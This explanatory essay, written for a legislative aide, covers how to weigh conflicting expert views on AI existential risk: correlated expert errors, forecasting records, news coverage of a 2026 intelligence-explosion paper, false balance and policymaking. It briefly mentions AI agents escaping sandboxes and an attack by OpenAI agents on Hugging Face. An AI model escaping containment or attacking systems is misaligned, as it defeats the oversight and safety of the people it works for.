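Two published counts of expert opinion produce opposite majorities, and both are far too small to settle the matter for the aide. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website of a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone, counts three Turing Award winners instead and finds a two-to-one majority for the opposite view. A larger count could also mislead her.

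Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, she learns nothing from hearing that a hundred followers agree, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Experts are seldom followers in this sense, but they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If a popular paper contains a mistake, they may all repeat it.

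Statisticians have a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate a quantity, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two of them have the same correlation, *r*. When *r* is 0, one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and when *r* is 1 they all make exactly the same error. The number of independent experts whose average would be equally reliable is

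n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. Ten experts with the same correlation count as 1.8, so the second ten add almost nothing. Averaging cancels out the errors that individuals make separately but leaves the error they share. However many experts the aide consults, the total can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. If she could find twenty whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about seven.

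Here *r* is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Two doctors who correctly diagnose a broken leg agree completely but share no error. Nobody can measure *r* for experts on AI risk while the right answer is unknown. The aide can use the formula to see why variety among experts matters more than their number, but not to work out how much weight the 1,100 signatures on an open letter deserve.

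One objection is that this treats ordinary scientific conversation as contamination, when experts who listen to one another may still add evidence. Goldman agrees that they may. A second expert might hear the first one's reasons, think of objections the first missed, find that they fail, and only then agree. The second expert's agreement adds evidence if it would be more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong.

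In an invented example, an expert would accept a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 40 percent of the time, so her acceptance doubles the odds that the claim is true. A colleague who copies her 90 percent of the time, whether she is right or wrong, adds no evidence. A more careful colleague agrees with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 45 percent when she is wrong. Even though he heard her argument first, his agreement doubles the odds again, to four times their original value.

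Discussion can also make every expert more accurate. The formula does not measure that improvement because it compares a group with one of its own members. Experts in a field who argue constantly may have highly correlated errors and still be much closer to the truth than experts who never talk to each other.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees with Goldman that going by numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that even opinions that are not independent can sometimes add weight. He argues that Goldman's formal argument against this depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady could be right in at least one case. If the aide knows nothing about a guru except that his followers chose him carefully from several rivals, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they now simply repeat his opinions.

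This is hard to apply to real people such as Hinton and Bengio. Both warned about AI risk in 2023 and said that the latest language models had changed their minds. They had known each other for decades and were reacting to the same systems, so the aide should not count them as two separate discoveries. But each had spent his career on the technology and had good reason to look for flaws in the other's argument before giving up a more comfortable view. She should count them as more than one expert but fewer than two, since the evidence doesn't support a more precise number.

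### Who has been right before

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns how they make them.

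All three Turing Award winners were right to keep working on neural networks when most of their colleagues thought the approach would fail. This is a good reason to listen to them about neural networks, but because they share this success, it doesn't help a reader choose between them when they disagree about AI risk.

Hinton's and LeCun's public predictions are less impressive. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still need radiologists, and he has since conceded that he got the timing wrong. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions like that correctly. The two men erred in opposite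 directions, but people remember these predictions because they were so wrong, so they are anecdotes and not a fair sample of either man's forecasts.

A fair comparison requires many people to answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament of this kind in 2022 with superforecasters and specialists. Four of the questions about AI now have answers. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the specialists had assigned a probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad question, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

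Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. In the same tournament, the specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The specialists' smaller error about AI does not necessarily mean that they are more likely to be right about extinction.

This conclusion is weak for two reasons. First, the four questions were closely related. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress was likely to get all four wrong, so the questions count as fewer than four tests, just as experts who share errors count as fewer experts. Second, predicting a test score takes a different skill from estimating extinction risk. A forecaster can extrapolate from past scores, but for extinction she has no past cases to use and must judge what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves would do.

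*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts disagreements about AI risk by type, gives some idea of how much of the dispute a forecasting record leaves out. For existential risk, it classes about 26 percent of the root disagreements as being about forecasts, 40 percent about causal models (what would lead to what), and 11 percent about values. Someone could have an excellent record of forecasting the pace of progress and still be wrong about whether fast progress leads to loss of control.

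Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Hinton puts the chance that humanity will still exist in thirty years at 80 to 90 percent, while LeCun considers it practically certain, so survival would shift the odds in LeCun's favour by a factor of at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

The aide can still ask each expert for a prediction she can check within a year. LeCun might predict how soon world models will overtake language models at some task, and Bengio might predict how often AI agents will break out of their sandboxes. Their answers would not show who is right about extinction, but if one of them refused to name anything that would count against his view, she would have a reason to trust him less.

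### How people explain the disagreement

The committee members will have their own explanations of why the experts disagree, and these may influence them more than anything the aide writes. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 342 Americans online about 56 things that experts might try to forecast. These covered climate change, crime, economics, the environment, health, politics and terrorism, and ranged from bicycle thefts over the next six months to whether Miami would be under water within fifty years.

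Each participant rated seven of the 56 forecasts, one from each area, so about forty people rated each forecast. For each one, they rated how often they thought experts disagreed about it, how complex and random the subject was, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and willing to admit uncertainty the experts were. The researchers then looked for the ratings that went with more perceived disagreement across the forecasts. They did not ask participants why experts disagree.

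No clear answer emerged for the sample as a whole, because thirteen statistical models fitted about equally well. Clearer patterns appeared when the researchers divided the participants into groups.

| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on tests of reasoning and number skills | A complex subject, a random subject, biased experts | 46% |
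| Lower scores on those tests | Less competent experts | 11% |
| Said they knew at least something about the subject | Biased experts | 25% |
| Said they knew little about it | Less competent experts | 20% |

People who said they knew the subject scored no better on the tests than those who said they didn't. Feeling informed was therefore associated with suspicion of the experts' motives, not with an appreciation of how hard the subject was. This is a warning for the aide, who will feel much better informed by the end of the day. The survey cannot show that feeling informed makes people suspicious, because people who already distrust experts may read more.

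Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, gave 605 Americans a short description of a real dispute about dark matter, marijuana or rising sea levels, and asked how often each of thirty possible causes lay behind scientific disagreements. The answers fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the difficulty of the subject. People tended to accept all three kinds of explanation. On a scale where 3 meant "sometimes" and 4 meant "often", the average for every group in every dispute was between 3.1 and 3.5.

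Education made no significant difference. This fits badly with the earlier survey, in which better-educated people also tended to score higher on the tests, and with an older Finnish study of disputes about food additives, in which educated people were the ones who favoured self-interest as an explanation. Attitudes seemed to matter more. In a second study, of 373 people who read about dietary salt or nanotechnology, those who distrusted scientists were more likely to blame interests and values for the disagreement. People who knew more science blamed complexity less for the disagreement about salt but more for the one about nanotechnology, so people may have judged each subject separately rather than applying one theory to all of science.

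Dieckmann and Johnson also describe a German experiment closer to the aide's situation, in which researchers varied where two disputing scientists worked. Participants blamed motives more often when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. If this carries over to AI, committee members who hear a company researcher contradict a professor will suspect the company researcher's motives before they consider whether the question is hard.

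No replication of these studies on AI has turned up. The nearest evidence is a study of trust by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. In the 2019 study, distrust went with blaming disagreement on interests and values, but distrust based on this fear may not follow that pattern. Someone with that fear might accuse LeCun of bias for playing down the danger, or might think that he and Hinton are both honest but that neither understands what he helped to build.

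## How certainty changes between a paper and a news report

Much of what the aide reads about AI risk comes from reporters, most of whom are also non-specialists. They had to decide which papers mattered, whom to interview and which doubts to leave out. Their articles may present findings as more or less certain than the papers do, and she can't tell which without checking the papers.

### Who sees the doubts

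In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how people's confidence in the accuracy of nuclear missiles depended on their relation to the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the figures' flaws. Officials who relied on the missiles without building them had fewer doubts. The people with the most doubts were those alienated from the programme, such as supporters of bombers, who could point out that nobody had ever fired one of these missiles over the North Pole. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips at the users, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

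The first half of the curve matches Collins's remark that science looks more decisive from a distance. The second half fits Mbeki, who got his doubts about AZT from people who rejected mainstream AIDS research altogether.

For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found that the modellers were sometimes worse than the users at spotting a model's faults, whereas MacKenzie's curve implies that producers are the best judges of their own work. The modellers had devoted years to the models, and some slipped into talking about simulated weather as if it were real. Lahsen also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because many teams contribute to a climate model, and each team uses parts that it did not make and may not understand well.

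The positions of AI developers and safety researchers on the curve depend on the claim. If the claim is that a company's new model is safe, its developers produced the evidence, the businesses that buy the model are the users, and safety researchers elsewhere may be among the alienated. If the claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe, safety researchers are the producers, the officials and campaigners who rely on their work are the users, and LeCun is probably among the alienated. MacKenzie's curve predicts that safety researchers have more doubts about the catastrophe claim than campaigners do. Lahsen's study is a reason to ask whether someone who has spent years making the case for a danger can still see the flaws in that case.

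Reporters could fall almost anywhere on MacKenzie's curve. One who repeats a laboratory's test results is like a user, and one who thinks the whole industry runs on hype is closer to the alienated. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, which would mean asking developers, safety researchers and reporters how sure they are of the same claim. Field's survey asked for opinions about AI rather than confidence in a particular finding, and it left out reporters. MacKenzie's curve was a sketch without numbers. The aide can use it to think of people she has not yet asked, but not to adjust the certainty in a news clipping for its author's position on the curve.

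### What a reporter can check

Jon Kåre Time (2025), a Norwegian science journalist who covered the Covid-19 pandemic, found that reporters often lack the knowledge to judge directly whether what an expert tells them is valid. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, he considers meta-expertise as one remedy and goes through Anderson's criteria as a way to exercise it.

Doing this properly is slow, which makes it difficult in practice. Time describes a reporter working alone on a Sunday shift who has to write about new dietary guidelines and will most likely ring someone already known for having opinions about them. Clapham's readers also used familiar names, but they knew which names a physicist ought to recognise, whereas a reporter may know a name only because other reporters quote it. Time calls the result "mutual legitimation", in which experts gain authority from appearing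 in the news and news outlets gain authority from quoting them.

Reporters also rank sources informally. According to Time, they often put university researchers at the top and see people from think tanks and campaign groups as more biased. That ranking is reasonable for many subjects but harder to apply to AI risk. Bengio works for both the Université de Montréal and his own non-profit, and the economist Anton Korinek works for both the University of Virginia and Anthropic, so a reporter could truthfully introduce either man by his university alone.

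Journalists can quote an expert instead of checking the claim. Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that journalists use quotations as a form of evidence and so avoid deciding who is right. "Hinton says AI could wipe out humanity" is accurate as long as Hinton said it, whatever the size of the danger. Experts are frequent news sources, making up 26 percent of sources online, 19 percent in print and 10 percent on television in a 2013 study of nine countries that Time cites.

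Carlson's criticism is weaker for AI risk than for most subjects. A reporter who quotes two doctors on whether a drug works could often have looked up the trials, but nobody can look up the probability of human extinction. Attributing the estimate to the person who made it is the honest course, as long as the reporter also explains how that person arrived at it.

For *Science in motion* (2022), Alice Fleerackers and colleagues interviewed 19 health and science journalists in the second year of the pandemic about how they vet preprints. The journalists weighed the benefit of getting useful findings out quickly against the risk of spreading misinformation. They treated unreviewed studies with extra scepticism, and some labelled them as preprints, which had not been normal practice. But many felt they lacked the time or expertise to vet the research fully.

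In another study, *I'd like to think I'd be able to spot one if I saw one*, Fleerackers and her co-authors asked 23 journalists in Europe and North America about predatory journals, which put profit ahead of proper editorial checks. Most were not very worried and trusted their usual habits, such as preferring familiar journals and professional-looking papers. Few seemed aware that these habits could make them overlook sound work in small, new or open-access journals, particularly those from poorer countries.

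The interviews record what journalists say they do, and a busy reporter may do less. The journalists' cues would also have failed with Weber's 1996 paper, which looked professional and came from a famous scientist. In AI safety, the cues could instead lead journalists to dismiss a good argument, because it may appear only on a forum that no journalist would recognise as a journal.

No comparable interviews with reporters who cover AI have turned up. In the closest study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed a good deal.

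News coverage may also affect what researchers take seriously. Time mentions evidence that scientists more often cite studies covered by the *New York Times* than other studies of equal quality. If the aide uses citation counts to judge which work researchers value, the counts may partly reflect news coverage.

### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper that the aide can compare with news reports about it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This would happen if AI systems did the research needed to build better AI systems, which would then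 do that research even faster.

Two of their claims attracted reporters. In one, Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest AI research projects lasting months "will be automated by mid-2028". According to an endnote, this comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three.

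The date depends heavily on which rate continues. The paper appeared 21 months before the middle of 2028. Suppose the best system at that point could manage tasks of one working day. By mid-2028, that length would reach 128 working days, or about six months, if it doubled every three months, but only eight working days if it doubled every seven. METR also explains in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that its main measure is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. The endnote refers only to tasks that systems "can complete", so this important qualification was missing before any reporter saw the paper.

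The other claim is that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of advances at today's pace would take five weeks. This depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call *r*, the returns to research effort. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI also supplies more research labour. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1.

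Chan and colleagues take their figures from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lay between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But the 17 months begin only once AI has fully automated AI research. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays where it is and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, gets in the way.

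Another endnote gives Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent probability ranges for *r*. Two of the three extend below 1. At 0.727, the bottom of one range, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last if the paper's other figures stayed the same, and there would be no explosion. Chan and colleagues discuss this uncertainty and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. However, a reader who stopped at the abstract would see the word "preliminary" but not "mixed" or the ranges.

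GovAI, the institute where Chan works, published a short summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on its website. The summary keeps the paper's word "preliminary" but leaves out "mixed". It names two obstacles that AI might overcome, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. It doesn't mention the shortage of computing power, a question the paper says needs more data to settle.

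Research on health news suggests that press releases affect how certain news stories sound. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the news stories that followed. When a release overstated the evidence that one thing caused another, 81 percent of the stories did so too, compared with 18 percent when the release did not. Some findings may simply be easier to exaggerate, so the releases may not explain all of that difference. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that reporters are the ones who remove the caveats.

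The first reports followed quickly. Axios published *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), and The Next Web published *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Brazil's Exame published *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) the same day. The South Korean site iNews24 published *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) less than nine hours after the Axios report.

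| Account | When AI could automate research projects lasting months | How certain an intelligence explosion is |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | By mid-2028, according to "tentative extrapolations" | Automation "might soon trigger one" |
| GovAI's summary | No date, though some experts think full automation is possible within a few years | Preliminary evidence suggests that it could happen |
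| Olson, Axios | Not mentioned | AI that improves itself "will create" one, but one is "far from certain" |
| Stan, The Next Web | By mid-2028, according to "tentative extrapolations" | Automation "could set off" one |
| Exame | By mid-2028, without "tentative" | It could happen but has not begun, and uncertainty is still great |
| 정, iNews24 | Mostly within two years, without "tentative" | It could happen if the trend continues |

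Olson's "far from certain" and 정's "within two years" describe different events. Olson was writing about an intelligence explosion, and 정 about the automation of long research projects, which could happen without one. An aide who saw only those two phrases would think the reporters had read different papers. "Within two years" was a fair paraphrase of "by mid-2028" in September 2026. But 정 also wrote that most such projects could be automated, which is more than Chan and colleagues claimed, and opened the article with the possibility of human extinction, which they mention as the extreme case.

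Olson's report shifts the paper's wording toward both certainty and doubt. It says self-improving AI "will" create an explosion and calls one "far from certain", but Chan and colleagues wrote neither. "Far from certain" is a reasonable paraphrase of their doubts, but "will" turns a possibility into a prediction. Someone who read only the opening of the article would come away with the prediction. Stan kept "tentative" but changed "will be automated" to "could be automated", which is slightly more cautious than the original.

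The most serious omission is in the Brazilian report, which is otherwise careful. Exame explains that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing holds the process back, but it does not mention that the year and a half starts after full automation. A reader could easily conclude that Chan and colleagues expect this by the spring of 2028. Omitting the starting point changes the estimate itself, which is worse than making an estimate sound too firm by leaving out the word "tentative".

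The reports also differ in whom they quote. Olson quotes nobody outside the group of authors. 정 takes a quotation from *The Wall Street Journal*, but it comes from Dawn Song, one of the authors. Exame quotes a critic, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, but he was objecting to warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, not to the paper. He also has an interest in the matter because AI companies buy his chips. Nine hours was little time to find an outside researcher who had read the paper through to the endnotes. None of the three reports includes an independent researcher's opinion of the paper or states whether anyone outside the team had reviewed it.

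Later accounts were further from the source. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), from Greece, closely resembles the GovAI summary but adds the warning about limits on computing hardware, which it credits to Axios. The writer may have gone to a news report for this caveat because the summary lacked it. In Russia, MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) relied on *The Guardian* and kept the point that the consequences are uncertain, but changed "intelligence explosion" to "information explosion" in one quotation. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, from Romania, also relied on *The Guardian* and usefully mentioned that LeCun was not among the authors.

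Most reporters who covered this paper kept the words "could" and "may", which are easy to carry over. They were more likely to drop the reasons behind an estimate and the conditions attached to it. The aide could have found those in the endnotes in about an hour, so it is worth checking the paper for any claim her committee might act on. This was only one paper, and its authors were unusually famous, so its coverage cannot establish what usually happens to caveats.

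### Two quotations and a count

A report can also misrepresent certainty even when every quotation in it is accurate. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to the warming and that it was entirely natural, although few climate scientists held the second view.

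The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether readers can correct for this. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), he gave participants a complete count of how many economists on an expert panel took each side of various questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. One group of participants saw only the counts, and another also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

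The participants who read the comments thought the experts agreed less. They also distinguished less clearly between the questions on which the economists agreed and those on which they were divided. Even where agreement was strong, they were less likely to think it was enough to guide government policy. The count gave them all the information they needed, but it did not fully correct the impression the two comments made.

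A stated count of experts can still help, depending on how it is presented. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook and colleagues gave Americans a news article that put climate scientists and contrarians on equal terms. The article alone lowered readers' estimates of how far scientists agreed, but it did not do so among people whom the researchers had first told about the scientific consensus or warned about how false balance misleads. Koehler's participants received no such warning, though the two experiments also differed in subject and wording, so the warning may not explain the different results. Even so, a reporter can easily put the count before the quotations.

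False balance can also change what people believe about the subject. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had 327 people read news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read that there was no link.

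All these experiments included at least some questions on which a large majority of experts agreed, so the researchers knew which impression was wrong. No such experiment on AI risk has turned up. If Koehler's result applies to AI risk, the aide should be careful with her own briefing. Even if she reports the AI Impacts survey accurately, quoting Hinton and LeCun afterwards might leave her committee remembering an even split between the two men.

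### Balance without a majority

The usual remedy for false balance is what the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody called weight-of-evidence reporting. A reporter who can't judge which side is right can still find out and report where most of the evidence and most experts stand. This works well for climate change, but answers to the latest AI Impacts survey were so spread out that leaving out either end of the range would imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

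Giving one person from each end equal space is not much better. For example, Exame's *Como sobreviver ao apocalipse da IA?* (2026) sets Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk against the argument of James Pethokoukis, of the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, that nobody has made a plausible case that an AI apocalypse is even possible. The article warns readers that nobody knows the real chance and that estimates vary widely. But a reader could still think the sceptics are policy analysts and the worried people are scientists, when LeCun and many other AI researchers are sceptics too.

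Hinton and Pethokoukis are also answering different questions. Hinton gives a probability, while Pethokoukis judges the quality of the arguments so far. Someone could agree that nobody has yet described a convincing route to catastrophe and still think catastrophe has a several percent chance of happening, because people often fail to foresee how things will go wrong.

The pairing also makes the two camps look further apart on policy than they are. According to Exame, Pethokoukis wants public measures of how far AI models improve themselves and isolated environments for agents that people can shut down quickly. Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, ask policymakers to consider very similar steps. A committee deciding on a bill may learn more from that overlap than from the difference between the two men's estimates of doom.

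A balanced news report on a dispute like this should show the range of expert opinion on one clearly stated question and identify whose opinions they are. A reporter could do this with the figures the aide took from the AI Impacts survey, including the share of people who did not reply. If there is room for only two quotations, one could come from someone near the middle of the range, who will probably be less quotable than Hinton or LeCun.

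One objection to reporting percentages is that the opinions behind them aren't firm enough to quantify, because the format of a question can change the answers so much. A reporter who takes this seriously might leave the percentages out and explain what the disagreement is about, such as whether LeCun's guardrails would hold. That is more useful to a reader who has ten minutes, but it takes more space than two quotations, and the reporter has to understand the argument.

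When one of the aide's cuttings quotes two experts against each other, she can write down the question each was answering. If the questions differ, the cutting does not show that the experts disagree, and she will need to find out what each thinks about the other's question before she tells the committee that they disagree.

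## How policymakers weigh conflicting expert evidence

Even a perfect account of what the experts think would not settle how a legislative committee should vote. One member might want strict rules because she considers a 1 percent chance of catastrophe far too high. Another might accept a figure of 10 percent and still vote against a bill imposing those rules because he thinks it would only push AI development abroad. More research on AI would not necessarily resolve their disagreement, because part of it is about policy.

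### What is known and what to do

Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) argue in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* that governments should publicly ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable before making "what is always a political decision". A technical question is about facts, such as whether an AI agent can escape a particular sandbox. The political question is what to do about them, such as whether to stop a company from releasing the agent until the company shows that the sandbox holds.

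In Weinel's fuller account, the technical and political parts of a decision influence each other. Politicians and citizens choose the questions for the experts and the standards the experts must meet. The experts' answers may then lead the politicians to ask a better question. Sometimes a decision doesn't need experts. If everyone involved opposes a new nuclear power station because they prefer small local sources of energy, they don't have to find out whether it would be safe.

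Mbeki broke the rule that a government may reject experts' advice but may not misreport their findings. In Weinel's version, this rule applies only when the experts agree and are sure enough of their answer. If they are fairly certain that a pesticide is safe, a government can still ban it because it wants all farming to be organic, as long as it doesn't claim that the experts found the pesticide dangerous or were unsure about it. Similarly, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a government could decide against new rules because it valued rapid progress more, but it could not honestly say that such attacks happen only in fiction.

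The aide faces a harder case, in which experts are unsure or divided. Weinel wants politicians to agree in advance on how certain an answer must be, which should stop them from raising the standard when they dislike the answer. If the answer falls short, neither side may use it. For example, if experts think genetically modified food is safe but are not certain enough, a government can't cite its safety as a reason to allow it or its danger as a reason to ban it. Estimates of extinction risk that range from zero to 99 percent would fail any sensible standard, so supporters of the aide's bill could not claim that experts have shown AI to be deadly, nor could opponents claim that experts have shown it to be harmless.

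But Weinel goes further, saying that decisions made under this much uncertainty should not be justified by any reference to technical knowledge. This is too strict. A member who says she is voting for the bill because experts can't rule out a catastrophe is describing the state of knowledge correctly. She is also making a political judgement, that the precautions are worth their drawbacks, and she should be free to say so.

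Weinel also expects experts to give politicians a single answer, if necessary by voting, with the chair breaking a tie. On AI risk, the result would depend on who was on the panel, and a five-to-four vote would look much the same to the minister as a unanimous one. In a footnote, he allows experts to submit a split report if they are too uncertain to give a single answer, and this option would suit AI risk better.

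Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued in 1993 that when the uncertainty or the stakes are extreme, scientific expertise should be considered alongside other concerns rather than given a separate role. The risk of human extinction meets that condition. Evans and Collins reply that people can make almost any issue look uncertain by contesting what the experts say, and then demand a part in the decision on those grounds. That is a good warning about disputes in general, but it has less force here because the leading researchers disagree among themselves even without outside challenges.

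Sheila Jasanoff gives a more practical reason for involving the public. She argues that experts left alone have often answered the wrong question. Weinel accepts this but replies that choosing the question belongs to the political part, where anyone may join in, so the two sides are closer than their quarrel suggests. His reply also makes the wording of a committee's question matter a lot, because the wording affects who counts as an expert, as it did with the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

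### A verdict and a range

For *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence from academics, publishers and companies, including OpenAI. Like most parliamentary reports, it relied more on this evidence than on a systematic review of research. The witnesses disagreed about catastrophic risk, and the committee had to make its own judgement. The peers thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. They urged the government to give more attention to AI's benefits and to nearer-term risks.

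By Weinel's standard, the peers answered a technical question they should have left to the experts. In the peers' defence, the experts had no agreed answer to give them, and a report saying only that opinions differed would have been little help to a minister. The phrase "highly likely" is a bigger problem. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which it means 80 to 90 percent. If the peers meant that, they left a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster within a decade, which is as high as Hinton's estimate for three decades. They probably had a much smaller chance in mind, but a minister could not tell that from the phrase.

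The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, takes the opposite approach. It summarises evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments, a division of labour close to the one Collins, Weinel and Evans recommend. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than a hundred experts contributed to it. More than thirty governments, and bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel.

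Reports that don't force a consensus describe the range of expert positions, for example on whether people could lose control of AI systems. This is fairer than a single verdict, but these reports generally don't count how many experts hold each position. A minister who reads that some experts find a scenario plausible and others do not can't tell whether the split is even or nine to one.

The outlook is just as uncertain. Progress up to 2030 could slow down or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. A minister can test a policy against each of these possibilities, even without knowing which to expect. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would be useful at any speed. A licensing system that takes four years to set up might work if progress slows, but would arrive too late if it accelerates.

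The case for such a report is that it saves every government from repeating the same search, and that a minister can cite it without seeming to favour one expert. It also makes some bad arguments harder to defend. If an official claims that no serious scientist is worried, critics can point to contrary evidence in a report that her own government may have helped to commission.

Critics can point out that the chair, Bengio, has publicly taken one side of the dispute and that the reviewers included AI companies. Bengio's opinions don't show that the text is slanted, and a chair with no opinion on AI risk would probably know too little about it. But LeCun's supporters have some reason to ask who decided which positions to describe. A more serious weakness is that the 2026 edition appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so anyone who relied on it that autumn would have missed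 the year's most important evidence about AI agents.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Legislators have to look at evidence before they can weigh it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested ways to get legislators to look at evidence on AI policy. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

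Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. The message contained a story, expert information, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each of these came in two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

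Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were just as effective as expert information. These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. If, hypothetically, 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, 64 would have engaged with the expert information and 67 with the story. The ethical messages did as well as the economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

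Schiff and Schiff (2024) call the stories "persuasive" in an article for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. The experiment doesn't support that word. A legislator may click on a story because she believes it, because she doubts it, or because she wonders who Robert Williams is. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably someone like the aide. Nobody asked the legislators what they believed before or afterwards, or looked at how they voted.

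The experiment also differs from the aide's problem. No office received conflicting views from two experts, so the experiment can't show how legislators choose between them. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few state legislators would have had a settled opinion about AI.

A stronger test would measure what legislators do about a bill. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the researcher Adam Zelizer describes an experiment of this kind in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who had not. A similar experiment on AI could give some legislators one expert's case and others two opposing cases, and see whether the second group disregarded both.

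### Misleading people with genuine studies

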